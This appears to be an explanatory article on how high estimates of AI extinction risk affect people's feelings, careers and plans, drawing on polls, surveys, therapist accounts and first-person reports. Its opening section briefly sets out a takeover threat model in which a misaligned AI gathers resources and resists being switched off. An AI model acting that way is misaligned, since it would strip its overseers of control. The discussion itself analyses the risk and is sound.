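# Psychological and life-plan changes reported by people who adopt high estimates of AI risk

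## What is a high estimate of AI risk, and who holds one?

Some people think artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to kill or disempower humanity within their lifetimes. They include employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Some people who hold this view report that it changed how they feel, what work they do, how much they save and whether they plan to have children.

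The worry rests on an argument about control. Companies train modern AI systems on vast amounts of data, which shapes what the systems do but gives no one a dependable way to choose or check their goals. Researchers call the task of making a system pursue what its developers intend "alignment". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. A system far more capable than people, with goals that differ from theirs, would have reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. People could lose control permanently, or die. Two further worries make this more pressing: AI that does AI research might improve its successors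 faster than anyone can check them, and each company fears that a less careful rival will build such a system first. Sceptics dispute most of these steps, above all the claim that future systems will have goals of this kind and the means to act on them.

### Risk estimates and timelines

A risk estimate, often called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "High" here means roughly 10% or more within the person's expected lifetime, though many people who say their lives have changed give 50% or more. An AI timeline is when a person expects AI to match or exceed humans at most tasks. A short timeline does not imply a high risk estimate, because someone can expect such AI by 2030 and still think it will turn out well.

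A risk estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome and period it covers. For example, an engineer and her brother might both say "20%" in 2026. She means the chance that every human will be dead by 2036, while he means the chance that humanity will permanently lose control of its future by 2100. He thinks people would survive in three out of four such outcomes, so he puts extinction at 5%. Assuming a constant annual risk, which is crude but allows a comparison, her estimate implies a 49% chance of extinction within thirty years. His implies about a 9% chance of loss of control and a 2% chance of extinction over the same period, so the two would view a pension very differently.

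### The spread of estimates

Real answers vary at least as much. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects), the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. One respondent, like the brother, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

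So at least three quarters of this group put the risk above 10%. But the organisers had invited people who already thought the risk was worth devoting their careers to, so the figures apply only to such people.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade. That looks milder than the Summit median, but it refers to a worse outcome and a far shorter period. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but gives no period for the figure. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned of the danger for decades, takes a much darker view. He and Eliezer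 Yudkowsky titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That claim is conditional, so turning it into a risk estimate also requires the chance that somebody does build it.

At the other end, some people with relevant expertise put the risk close to zero. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and forecasters with strong track records. Their estimates of the risk that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ranged from under one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven participants who answered exactly zero. Other critics think the question itself does harm. According to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues.

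Surveys of AI researchers at large give estimates between these extremes. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, as Nolan recounts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The 2023 round reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The middle half of their dates for an even chance of fully automating human work ranged from around 2045 to beyond 2120, which is late by present standards. These answers predate the systems that alarmed people in 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think today.

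Many people call anyone with a high estimate a "doomer", but the label is disputed. Lichtenberg uses it in a headline as if it were a plain description, whereas Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, treats it as name-calling in a debate that has turned tribal. The label also doesn't distinguish a cheerful person who puts the risk at 12% from a gloomy one who puts it at 95%.

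### September 2026

For years such numbers circulated mainly among researchers and people close to them. On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a long social media post. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and gave his own figure in that reply. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for AI far beyond human ability.

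The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Politicians reacted within 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The heads of the main AI companies publicly supported slower development, but President Trump was soon calling fears of extinction a hoax, according to SmarterArticles.

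Lichtenberg finds little new in Coxon's argument. To explain why it caught on when earlier warnings had not, he points to the political climate. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in the United States that spring, so the audience already distrusted the industry. He also considers what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about the size of the risk, though it did mean that many people met the idea for the first time.

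### What the public says when pollsters ask

A year earlier, a majority of Americans thought a stark version of the claim was likely. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025 and asked how likely several predictions about AI were to "come true at some point in the future", including "AI will destroy humanity". Twenty per cent called it very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% in total, after rounding), while 47% called it unlikely. Unlike most questions in the survey, this one had no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to choose likely or unlikely.

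Other answers in that survey suggest that some respondents held their opinions lightly. Sixty-three per cent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, while 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least roughly a quarter of respondents must have called both likely.

The week after Coxon's post, from 13 to 15 September 2026, the firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for *Politico*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. A poll from the previous October used a different scale, so the ten-point increase between the two may not mean that belief rose, although SmarterArticles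 writes that it did. For example, a person who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably call that a moderate risk to humanity and also call the event unlikely.

Polls with softer wording count still more people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", though people can be concerned about a possibility they consider remote. In the same poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Most high estimates rest on the second worry.

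Several polls have found much less fear. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. "Extinct" is narrower than "destroyed", and registered voters are not all adults, but neither difference obviously explains why this figure is half the Yahoo/YouGov one. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. The number is much lower when people have to choose among dangers. In one earlier American poll that asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

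Most of the 402 US participants in a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hedrih (2026) presented the result in March 2026, in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. But the researchers collected the answers in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, so the study is weak evidence about current opinion.

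The pollsters never asked for a probability within a stated period, so we cannot tell from these polls how many Americans hold a high estimate in the sense defined above.

### Assent and adoption

On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to SmarterArticles, the campaign group PauseAI described it as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The essay compares that turnout with the 53% and concludes that the public's belief moves almost nobody to act. The comparison is loose because the march was British and the polls American, and the march took place half a year before Coxon's post. People also stay away from marches for many reasons, such as thinking that marching will change nothing.

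Jain's survey provides a better measure because Jain asked the same people both questions. Only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

The gap is between assent, which is agreeing with a claim when asked, and adoption, which is letting the claim guide one's feelings and plans. Polls measure assent. People who report sleepless nights, new careers or abandoned pensions have adopted the belief, and no survey has counted them. Outward behaviour doesn't reliably show adoption either. In November 2026, posts urging people to stock up on food, water and generators were spreading online, and AI was among the fears behind them. But the prepping researcher Michael Mills told Walker (2026), in *The internet's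 latest obsession*, that such fears are mostly "an overall reaction to uncertainty" and seldom about one particular disaster.

People who assent to a high estimate of AI risk rarely go on to adopt it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by people who want the public to press for regulation, tries to explain why. It tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs scored highest, children did well and existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst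 theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among those aged 18 to 24.

The paper offers three explanations. First, reminders of death make people defensive, so they play down or reject the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic to them. Third, people engage most readily with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. All three are plausible, but the experiment didn't test any of them. It ranked messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked theme may have influenced some people. Respondents may also have found job losses more believable or easier to do something about. The defensive reaction didn't stop an explicit warning of extinction from reaching a huge audience eleven months later, although reading a post takes far less effort than acting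 on it.

In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, without offering data, that members of the AI safety community are unusual in their ability to take in messages about mortal danger and remain effective. If they are right, people who adopt a high estimate differed from other people before they heard the argument, and some of what they later attribute to the belief may predate it.

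## What do people say it feels like?

Nobody seems to have surveyed people with high estimates of AI risk as a group. The closest substitute is a 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and related causes, such as building effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Spencer Greenberg, whose team ran the survey, discussed the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers of this kind. The number of respondents ranged from 60 to 110 per question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

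The team asked them to pick, from a list, the psychological difficulties they faced in their work. The median respondent picked six.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
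| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said these difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg concludes that most people in this work struggle without having a clinical disorder.

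The most common complaint is about work, and the least common is fear of death. Only about 9% of respondents mentioned death when describing their difficulties in their own words. With so few respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of roughly nine to thirteen percentage points on the figures near 50%, so the order of the four items between 54% and 60% means little. The gap between 68% and 22% is too wide to be due to chance.

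These figures apply only loosely to people with high estimates of AI risk. Greenberg did not report respondents' risk estimates or break the results down by cause, so the figures combine campaigners against factory farming with researchers who expect extinction. The survey also missed people who had already left the work in distress, and people who have high estimates but work in unrelated fields.

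### What therapists describe

On an 80,000 Hours episode she hosted, Luisa Rodriguez summarised what she had heard from a couple of therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risks. Some people start with a high, which gives way to a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. They become hypervigilant, constantly watching for signs of danger. They check news sites and X compulsively and feel they can't slow down during a crisis. Over time, the stress can turn into burnout, often in cycles. One survey respondent wrote of swinging from "being frantic and anxious" to being burnt out and procrastinating. Others become hopeless when the problem turns out to be harder than they had thought.

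Greenberg compares the news checking to the habits of a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend studies the weather reports and cancels if conditions look doubtful. He learns from each safe flight that flying is safe provided he checks, so the fear never fades. Someone who reads every item of AI news may be learning a similar rule, although most items only remind them of a danger they already knew about. Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe, whereas AI may not be. But reading another article doesn't make anyone safer, even if the danger is real.

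In 2023 a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, described six patterns among his clients. He illustrated each with a short story about one person, which shows what the problem looks like but not how common it is:

- An engineer at a start-up that fights ageing decides that AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing anyway. He quits his job as pointless, and wonders whether to bother flossing.
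- An anxious woman can't find out whether she has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes it worse.
- A researcher who lives far from the main centres of the field has made AI safety his whole identity, down to a tattoo. His family listens politely to him at a birthday party, and he goes home feeling that they don't get it.
- A student works on nothing else until he burns out, and becomes depressed because he can no longer work.
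- A recent graduate finds everyone in the field so impressive that he hardly dares apply for jobs. When he does, he collects rejections and takes a job elsewhere.
- An academic finds the arguments for the danger solid, but famous scientists dismiss them, and she wonders whether she is overreacting.

A reader with no involvement in AI safety replied that he had all six problems. The therapist agreed that they occur elsewhere, but said he saw them far more often in clients who worked on AI safety. Burnout and self-doubt are common in many competitive professions, so the therapist's observation doesn't settle whether the belief itself causes the distress. The engineer's trouble is harder to explain by working conditions, because it follows directly from what he expects AI to do.

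By the autumn of 2026, therapists were also hearing about AI from people outside this community. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told *The New York Times* that fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday, even with clients who don't work in tech, as Coleman reported in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026). Her remarks appeared about three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Thompson called AI an existential threat unlike any she had seen in her career, though clients who fear AI may be worried about losing their jobs.

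In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the research, the psychiatrist So Hye Jo (2026) distinguishes five kinds of anxiety: about keeping up with the technology, losing one's occupation, opaque systems that people can't control, the blurring line between humans and machines, and catastrophe. Only the last clearly concerns human survival. Jo describes it as a persistent but poorly defined fear, which media stories and expert warnings can strengthen in people who have had no bad experience with AI themselves. Jo does not regard AI anxiety as a psychiatric diagnosis and finds only limited evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms.

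Researchers have measured the last kind badly. The main questionnaire that Jo recommends has four parts, on learning to use AI, job loss, dependence on AI systems and human-like machines, but none on extinction. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 study, provides very little evidence about how people respond to AI. It reported that 96% of 300 participants feared death, 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness and 87.7% felt guilt, and it presented these as responses to advances in AI. But one of the statements put to participants was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", which doesn't mention AI, and 90.3% said yes to it. Greenberg's research on the general population found that some people think about death five times a day while others go more than a year without doing so. So either the study's sample was unusual or its questionnaire encouraged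 people to say yes.

### How the feeling develops

First-person accounts are weaker evidence of how common these feelings are, because their writers are self-selected. But unlike the survey, they show the order in which things happened.

One man who worked in policy in London described his experience from 2017 to 2023 in short scenes written from memory, which he rates as so-so. On a country walk in 2017, a researcher from Google DeepMind told him that AI would soon be able to do anything a human can. He didn't really believe it. The following summer, he cycled round a London park listening to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI far beyond human ability, and worried more about sunburn than about AI. Within weeks, the arguments had begun to feel like a storm moving in. Then a friend told him that experts expected this to take at least another forty years, and his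 worry eased a little.

In 2021 the narrator meets a doctoral student in machine learning who is sure that AI is going to kill him. Nobody in the student's lab takes the idea seriously, which makes him feel lonely and slightly mad. The narrator suspects lockdown has more to do with these feelings. A year later the student has left his doctorate and feels much better, though he still thinks AI will probably kill him. That summer the narrator also meets a cheerful safety researcher whose colleagues all pay the minimum into their pensions.

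The narrator began to feel dread in February 2023, more than four years after he first encountered the arguments about AI risk. Most mornings he woke with a vague sense of doom, and from his window he pictured swarms of drones over the rooftops, a plague, or the flash of a bomb. He describes the feeling as a dull, empty sense that there is no future. He had been reading post after post about doom while AI advanced quickly, but he also points to the winter darkness, his anxious temperament and not yet having funding for the project he lived on. He didn't work out his own estimate of the risk until March, when he sat down with a friend and arrived, doubtfully, at about 20%.

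At Easter he explains his fears to his family, which is a relief and easier than talking about his career. In June he hosts an event on governing AI and asks the guests to mark their views on a wall chart. Most put the chance of catastrophe at around 25% and human-level AI about twenty years away, but a second group says about 75% and seven years. Just before introducing the first speaker, he looks at the second group's marks and feels a pang in his stomach.

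Others describe a much faster onset. In a forum thread about how shorter AI timelines had affected people, one person wrote that their timeline had shrunk by about twenty years within a few months. They compared it to a terminal diagnosis, made harder because hardly anyone around them shared or understood it. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped. Another slept badly from April to July, then managed to treat the idea as abstract again, after which it seemed not to hurt, apart from occasional flashes of dread. A third spent weeks in a daze after reading an especially bleak essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later felt more or less all right.

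In these answers, the worst distress often passed within months, while the belief stayed. But people who are still very distressed may not feel like answering questions on a forum, and people who felt nothing have little to write about. One person did report hardly any emotional effect, because frailty, dementia and poverty in old age seemed more frightening than dying.

### Fear, grief, disorientation, isolation and guilt

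The word "anxiety" is too broad to distinguish the feelings these people describe. The feelings are about different things, so a change in circumstances that relieved one might not affect another.

People describe fear of death or suffering, often someone else's. A mother in the effective altruism community writes that she thinks the risk is bad because of the value that would be lost over trillions of years of future life, but she feels terror that her son won't reach adulthood. She was hit hard by the news that a friend's spouse had a condition with a 1% chance of being fatal, and she can't honestly say that humanity's odds are better than that. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, left her in tears. She now limits how long she thinks about her son's future because she worries that she would break if she looked too hard. She hardly considers futures in which he lives on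 and suffers.

People grieve for the future they had counted on, and they can do so even if AI turns out well. One man looked at his only pair of winter boots and thought that he would probably never buy another. He thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within twenty years. He also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, which would be so good that he expects a better life, on average, than he would have had without AI. He still grieves, because he had hoped to raise a family in a world much like the present one, and he thinks that world is going away whether or not people survive. A reader replied that if AI turned out well, he wouldn't miss the old world at all and would grieve only for those who had died too early to see the new one.

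A friend of the mother compares his experience to walking across a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything is normal, but now and then he looks down and the vertigo overwhelms him. He is cheerful by nature, so he finds it more disorienting than harrowing. Someone else she knows struggles with ordinary decisions because they can no longer picture the options. Parents, for example, used to have some idea of what each stage of a child's life would look like. This feeling depends more on a person's timeline than on their risk estimate. Someone who is confident that AI will turn out well, but expects a century of change in a year or two, could feel it just as strongly.

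People who think AI is very dangerous can feel isolated for several reasons. Therapists Rodriguez spoke to for 80,000 Hours said that strangers, friends and relatives may think someone with these beliefs is an alarmist or has joined a cult. A coach who works with people in AI safety says that when her clients try to talk about their feelings with sympathetic friends, the conversation tends to turn into a twenty-minute lecture on the technology, or the friend rushes to reassure them that somebody must have it under control. She points out that she earns her living by offering an alternative. People who share the fear can also fall out with one another. Some think that safety researchers should work inside the leading AI companies and others think this speeds up the danger, so two close friends may each suspect the other of helping to bring about the catastrophe.

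Some of the loneliness is more mundane. In a survey of people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, 26 of the 36 who answered said they had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing that career. Their biggest practical complaints were a lack of local jobs and a lack of mentors.

The guilt that 56% of Greenberg's respondents reported is mostly about resting. One of them wrote that, because the world's needs are practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Even an evening of board games feels like time that should have gone to preventing a disaster. Parents can also feel guilty about what might happen to their children. One learned how serious the threat might be only after the birth of a second child, and can't stop feeling responsible, while recognising that the feeling is irrational.

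### Excitement, meaning, company and ordinary days

Rodriguez remembers feeling a high when she became convinced of these risks. She told 80,000 Hours listeners that she felt she had learned "something important and true about the world" and had a chance to work on it while few others took it seriously. The ideas were also fun to think about, almost like a good science fiction novel. She finds this awkward to admit, but the therapists she consulted said it was common. Greenberg isn't surprised, because he says people in many fields enjoy having special knowledge that bears on the fate of the world. The thrill is therefore not evidence for or against the ideas.

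Some people say that working on AI risk improved their mental health. Greenberg's team asked respondents how much difficulty the work had caused for their mental health, with answers running from none to a lot. A couple of them complained that they couldn't report an improvement. Hopelessness had been among their biggest problems, and taking up the work had largely resolved it. Others found their anxiety easier to bear once they were doing something, even something small. The number of people who benefit in this way is unknown because the scale measured only difficulty.

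The sense of purpose can also add to the guilt. Rodriguez suspects she drives herself so hard partly because she likes to think she is one of the few people who could make a difference, which she calls a bit of a saviour complex. Someone who believed their contribution was small could take a weekend off more easily, but might also find the work less meaningful.

Greenberg considers connection to a community one of the main attractions of these ideas. For someone whose relatives change the subject, it is probably a relief to be among people who don't need the ideas explained. But the shared focus can become too much. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been to social events in the San Francisco Bay Area where he couldn't have a single conversation about anything but AI.

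Some people say that ordinary life has become more precious. A father who lectures on global catastrophes thinks every day about the risk that his two-year-old son won't grow up, but it doesn't trouble him much. The boy began life in neonatal intensive care, with worse odds than his father gives him now. The father believes that knowing about the risks has made him more grateful for each moment together. Another person wants to visit the climbing crags they have always dreamed of while they still can. The person who likened shorter timelines to a terminal diagnosis, and needed antidepressants to get through it, has started throwing more parties for the people they love.

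## Is the belief itself the cause?

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and can't sleep may blame the belief, but a three-month contract, a habit of worrying that dates from childhood, or evenings spent with colleagues who rarely stop working could also keep her awake. If people who share her estimate but sleep well seldom answer mental health surveys, cases like hers will look more common than they are.

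High estimates probably cause some of the distress people report, especially the dread of dying early and grief for the future they had expected. Someone without the belief would be very unlikely to have those feelings about AI. Burnout, self-doubt and trouble switching off are more common complaints, and ordinary working conditions could explain much of them. Nobody seems to have tracked risk estimates and distress in the same people over time, so it is unknown how much of the distress comes from the belief and how much from working conditions.

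The explanations also overlap. People who think the stakes are enormous may change careers and work so hard that they burn out. The belief is then a cause of the burnout, but a shorter working week could relieve the burnout without changing their estimate of the risk.

### Insecure work

In 2026 a writer on an effective altruism forum cited Greenberg's survey as a sign that people in AI safety are struggling. A commenter from outside the field suspected that insiders were drawn to the flattering explanation that they suffer because their work is so important. The commenter suggested that the distress might instead come from long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers, which are familiar from other workplaces. Early-career academics report similar difficulties, even though few of them expect their research to determine whether humanity survives.

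Someone replied that academia was a poor comparison because it has bad pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and little job security, while AI safety has plenty of money. If people in a well-funded field are just as distressed, something else must be adding to the strain. The commenter suggested exposure to catastrophic risk, which might build up into burnout, compassion fatigue and something like vicarious trauma (harm from prolonged contact with other people's suffering).

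Another comment disputed the premise that AI safety jobs are secure. By one 2025 estimate, which is probably an undercount, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. Among 647 alumni of nine such fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point. MATS, a research training programme, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4% to 7%. In one MATS cohort, three of the 18 members were unemployed five months after their funding extension ended.

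The ratio of fellowships per year to staff at one moment means little because the two are different quantities. But short-term positions are clearly common, which weakens the argument that only catastrophic risk could explain the distress. The figures don't show that the people on short contracts are the distressed ones, and Greenberg reported no comparison between fellows and permanent staff. The questions he described also didn't cover risk estimates or respondents' mental health before they started the work.

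One participant in the exchange had long felt sad about how badly the world directs its resources, but felt it far more viscerally when trying to help with AI safety than they had with animal welfare or poverty. A lifelong anxious temperament alone can't explain why one cause affected the same person more than others. The participant suspected, though, that they had just got better at shutting out the older causes.

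### What the academic figures measure

The commenter who proposed the comparison had used GPT to find the academic figures. The main ones look like this beside Greenberg's:

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Academics | What the academic figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% | PhD students who ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% | PhD students with frequent imposter thoughts |
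| Anxiety | 54% | 17% | PhD students above a cut-off on a symptom questionnaire |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% | PhD students above a cut-off on a symptom questionnaire |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Doctoral researchers who were severely or very severely lonely |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns |

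Greenberg's respondents ticked a difficulty if they thought they had it. The 24% for depression comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 16 studies of 23,469 PhD students. Those students answered questions about their symptoms over the past week or two, and the researchers counted everyone who scored above a threshold. A person can tick "hopelessness or depression" while scoring well below that threshold, so we can learn almost nothing from how close 29% and 24% are.

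A fairer comparison might even favour the people in Greenberg's survey. He gave no percentages for clinical disorders, but his "very few" sounds like less than 24% or 17%. But Satinsky and colleagues note that screening questionnaires find about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do, so the academic figures are probably too high as well.

Rates in academia also vary so widely that either side could find a supporting figure. Satinsky and colleagues pooled studies with depression rates ranging from 10% to 47%. In *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students*, a study of 1,265 people at a university in Barcelona, 46.5% passed the threshold. In *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, 57% did.

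Rates of imposter feelings are also hard to compare. The commenter took the 42% from *A study into the mental health of PhD students in Australia* (Mills, Read and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 302 students. But *Impostor phenomenon and its association with perceived stress and anxiety among students* found frequent or intense imposter feelings in 65.6% of students in medical and social sciences at a Swedish university. The 60% in Greenberg's survey is not high by comparison.

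The pandemic distorts the last two rows of the table. *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 222 people in Berlin in January and February 2021, during a strict lockdown. Three quarters said the pandemic had worsened their wellbeing, so the 24% may overstate how lonely doctoral researchers usually are. Yet only 4% passed the threshold for anxiety. The 51% comes from a *Nature* survey in summer 2020, which more than 7,600 postdocs chose to answer. The commenter also attributed rates of 39.3% for anxiety symptoms and 26.5% for depressive symptoms to that survey. Neither figure is in the journal's editorial on the results, which reports that 23% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work.

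Swedish health records provide much better evidence that demanding work can harm people. In *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared*, Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues (2024) followed 3,407 PhD students from four years before they started to four years after, and compared them with people who stopped after a master's degree. In a given year, 6.7% of the PhD students received a diagnosis or medication for depression, against 5.6% of the comparison group. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand, and the gap appeared only after the PhD began. A tendency for troubled people to choose PhDs therefore does not explain the gap, and the work, or something that came with it, seems to have caused it.

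Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, found the same pattern in Swedish prescriptions. Before starting their studies, PhD students used psychiatric medication about as much as similar people with master's degrees. By the fifth year of the PhD, their use had risen by 40%, and it fell notably after that, when most of them graduated. Given this timing, the PhD work probably contributed to the rise.

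Neither study involved fear of extinction, so demanding work can cause distress without it. But the effect on depression was small, about one extra case per ninety students. The effect could be larger in AI safety, because Swedish universities employ their PhD students and give them strong labour rights, which someone on a string of ten-week fellowships doesn't have.

### Anxiety that came first

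Anxious people may be more likely to adopt a high estimate. Someone who habitually looks for danger may read more warnings, remember them better and find them more convincing. Low mood could also make a bad outcome seem more likely. In either case, distress and high estimates would be correlated even if the estimates did not cause the distress.

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that he has always tended to look for what could go wrong. When he was younger, he could spoil a weekend with his own thoughts. But he expects high rates of worry even among people in this work who don't share his temperament, because the problems feel so large and people feel responsible for solving them. A critic of effective altruism with a background in mental health argues that the movement attracts people who are looking for purpose or somewhere to belong, and that neurodivergent people are probably overrepresented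 in it. The critic presents no data on either point.

Earlier psychiatric illness predicts later illness among academics. In the Berlin study by Naumann and colleagues, 16% had received a psychiatric diagnosis before starting their doctorate, and about half of that group received another one afterwards. Only 13% of those without an earlier diagnosis received one during the doctorate. If AI safety attracts people with a history of anxiety, a high rate of distress would be unsurprising whatever they believed. The Swedish records are a reason not to assume that it does, because people suspected the same of PhD students and were wrong, at least in Sweden.

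### Who answers and who writes

Even an accurate questionnaire gives misleading results if the people who answer it aren't representative. Suppose 30% of people in a field are struggling, and they are twice as likely as others to answer a survey about mental health. About 46% of respondents will then be struggling. A survey can also underestimate the rate, since burnt-out people may ignore it.

Selection can also distort the relationship between belief and distress. A survey advertised as about "AI and mental health" would attract people who worry about AI and people with poor mental health. Respondents with low estimates would then be unusually distressed, which could hide a real effect of high estimates. First-person posts make the effect look larger, since people who felt no distress rarely write them.

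### A community that admires overwork

Greenberg thinks some people in these fields compete over who can push themselves hardest, because they expect others to admire them for it. Rodriguez recognised this in herself. She had assumed she worked hard purely to do good, but realised she also wants people to admire her and her manager to see her as a good student.

In parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, people can work, live and socialise almost entirely with others in AI safety. One resident at a shared office there burned out quickly in the summer of 2026 and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and conversation at lunch, at home and at parties kept returning to AI. A senior programme manager gave the belief a larger role, saying that people burn out even when their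 hours aren't the longest, because they can always justify a bit more work if it might help prevent extinction.

People who share the community's beliefs don't always feel better living away from it, though they should if the community were the main problem. One forum participant who had returned to an ordinary job in Philadelphia wrote that thinking about AI safety at all outside the Bay Area was "a bit crazymaking", because so few people around them understood or supported it. People who leave the community escape some of the pressure but also lose the company of others who share their concerns.

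If Greenberg's team recorded which cause each respondent works on, it could compare people in AI safety with campaigners against factory farming, who belong to much the same community but whose cause doesn't usually involve expecting to die early. Similar levels of guilt and burnout in the two groups would favour the community as an explanation. More distress among people in AI safety would favour the belief, although short contracts could also explain it if they are more common in that field.

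### Fear of climate change and nuclear war

Researchers have studied other large-scale fears for longer than fear of AI. In *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries, and 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. According to HuffPost's *Young People Worldwide Are Extremely Anxious About The Climate Crisis*, 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily life and functioning.

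This survey shows that a frightening prospect can trouble very large numbers of people who don't work on it, which weakens the idea that such distress is only an occupational problem. But Hickman and colleagues questioned each person only once, in May or June 2021. They measured how many young people blame climate change for their difficulties, and someone who is already anxious may fix on climate change as the reason. They also correlated distress with young people's views of their governments, but a correlation can't show whether distrust increases distress or the reverse.

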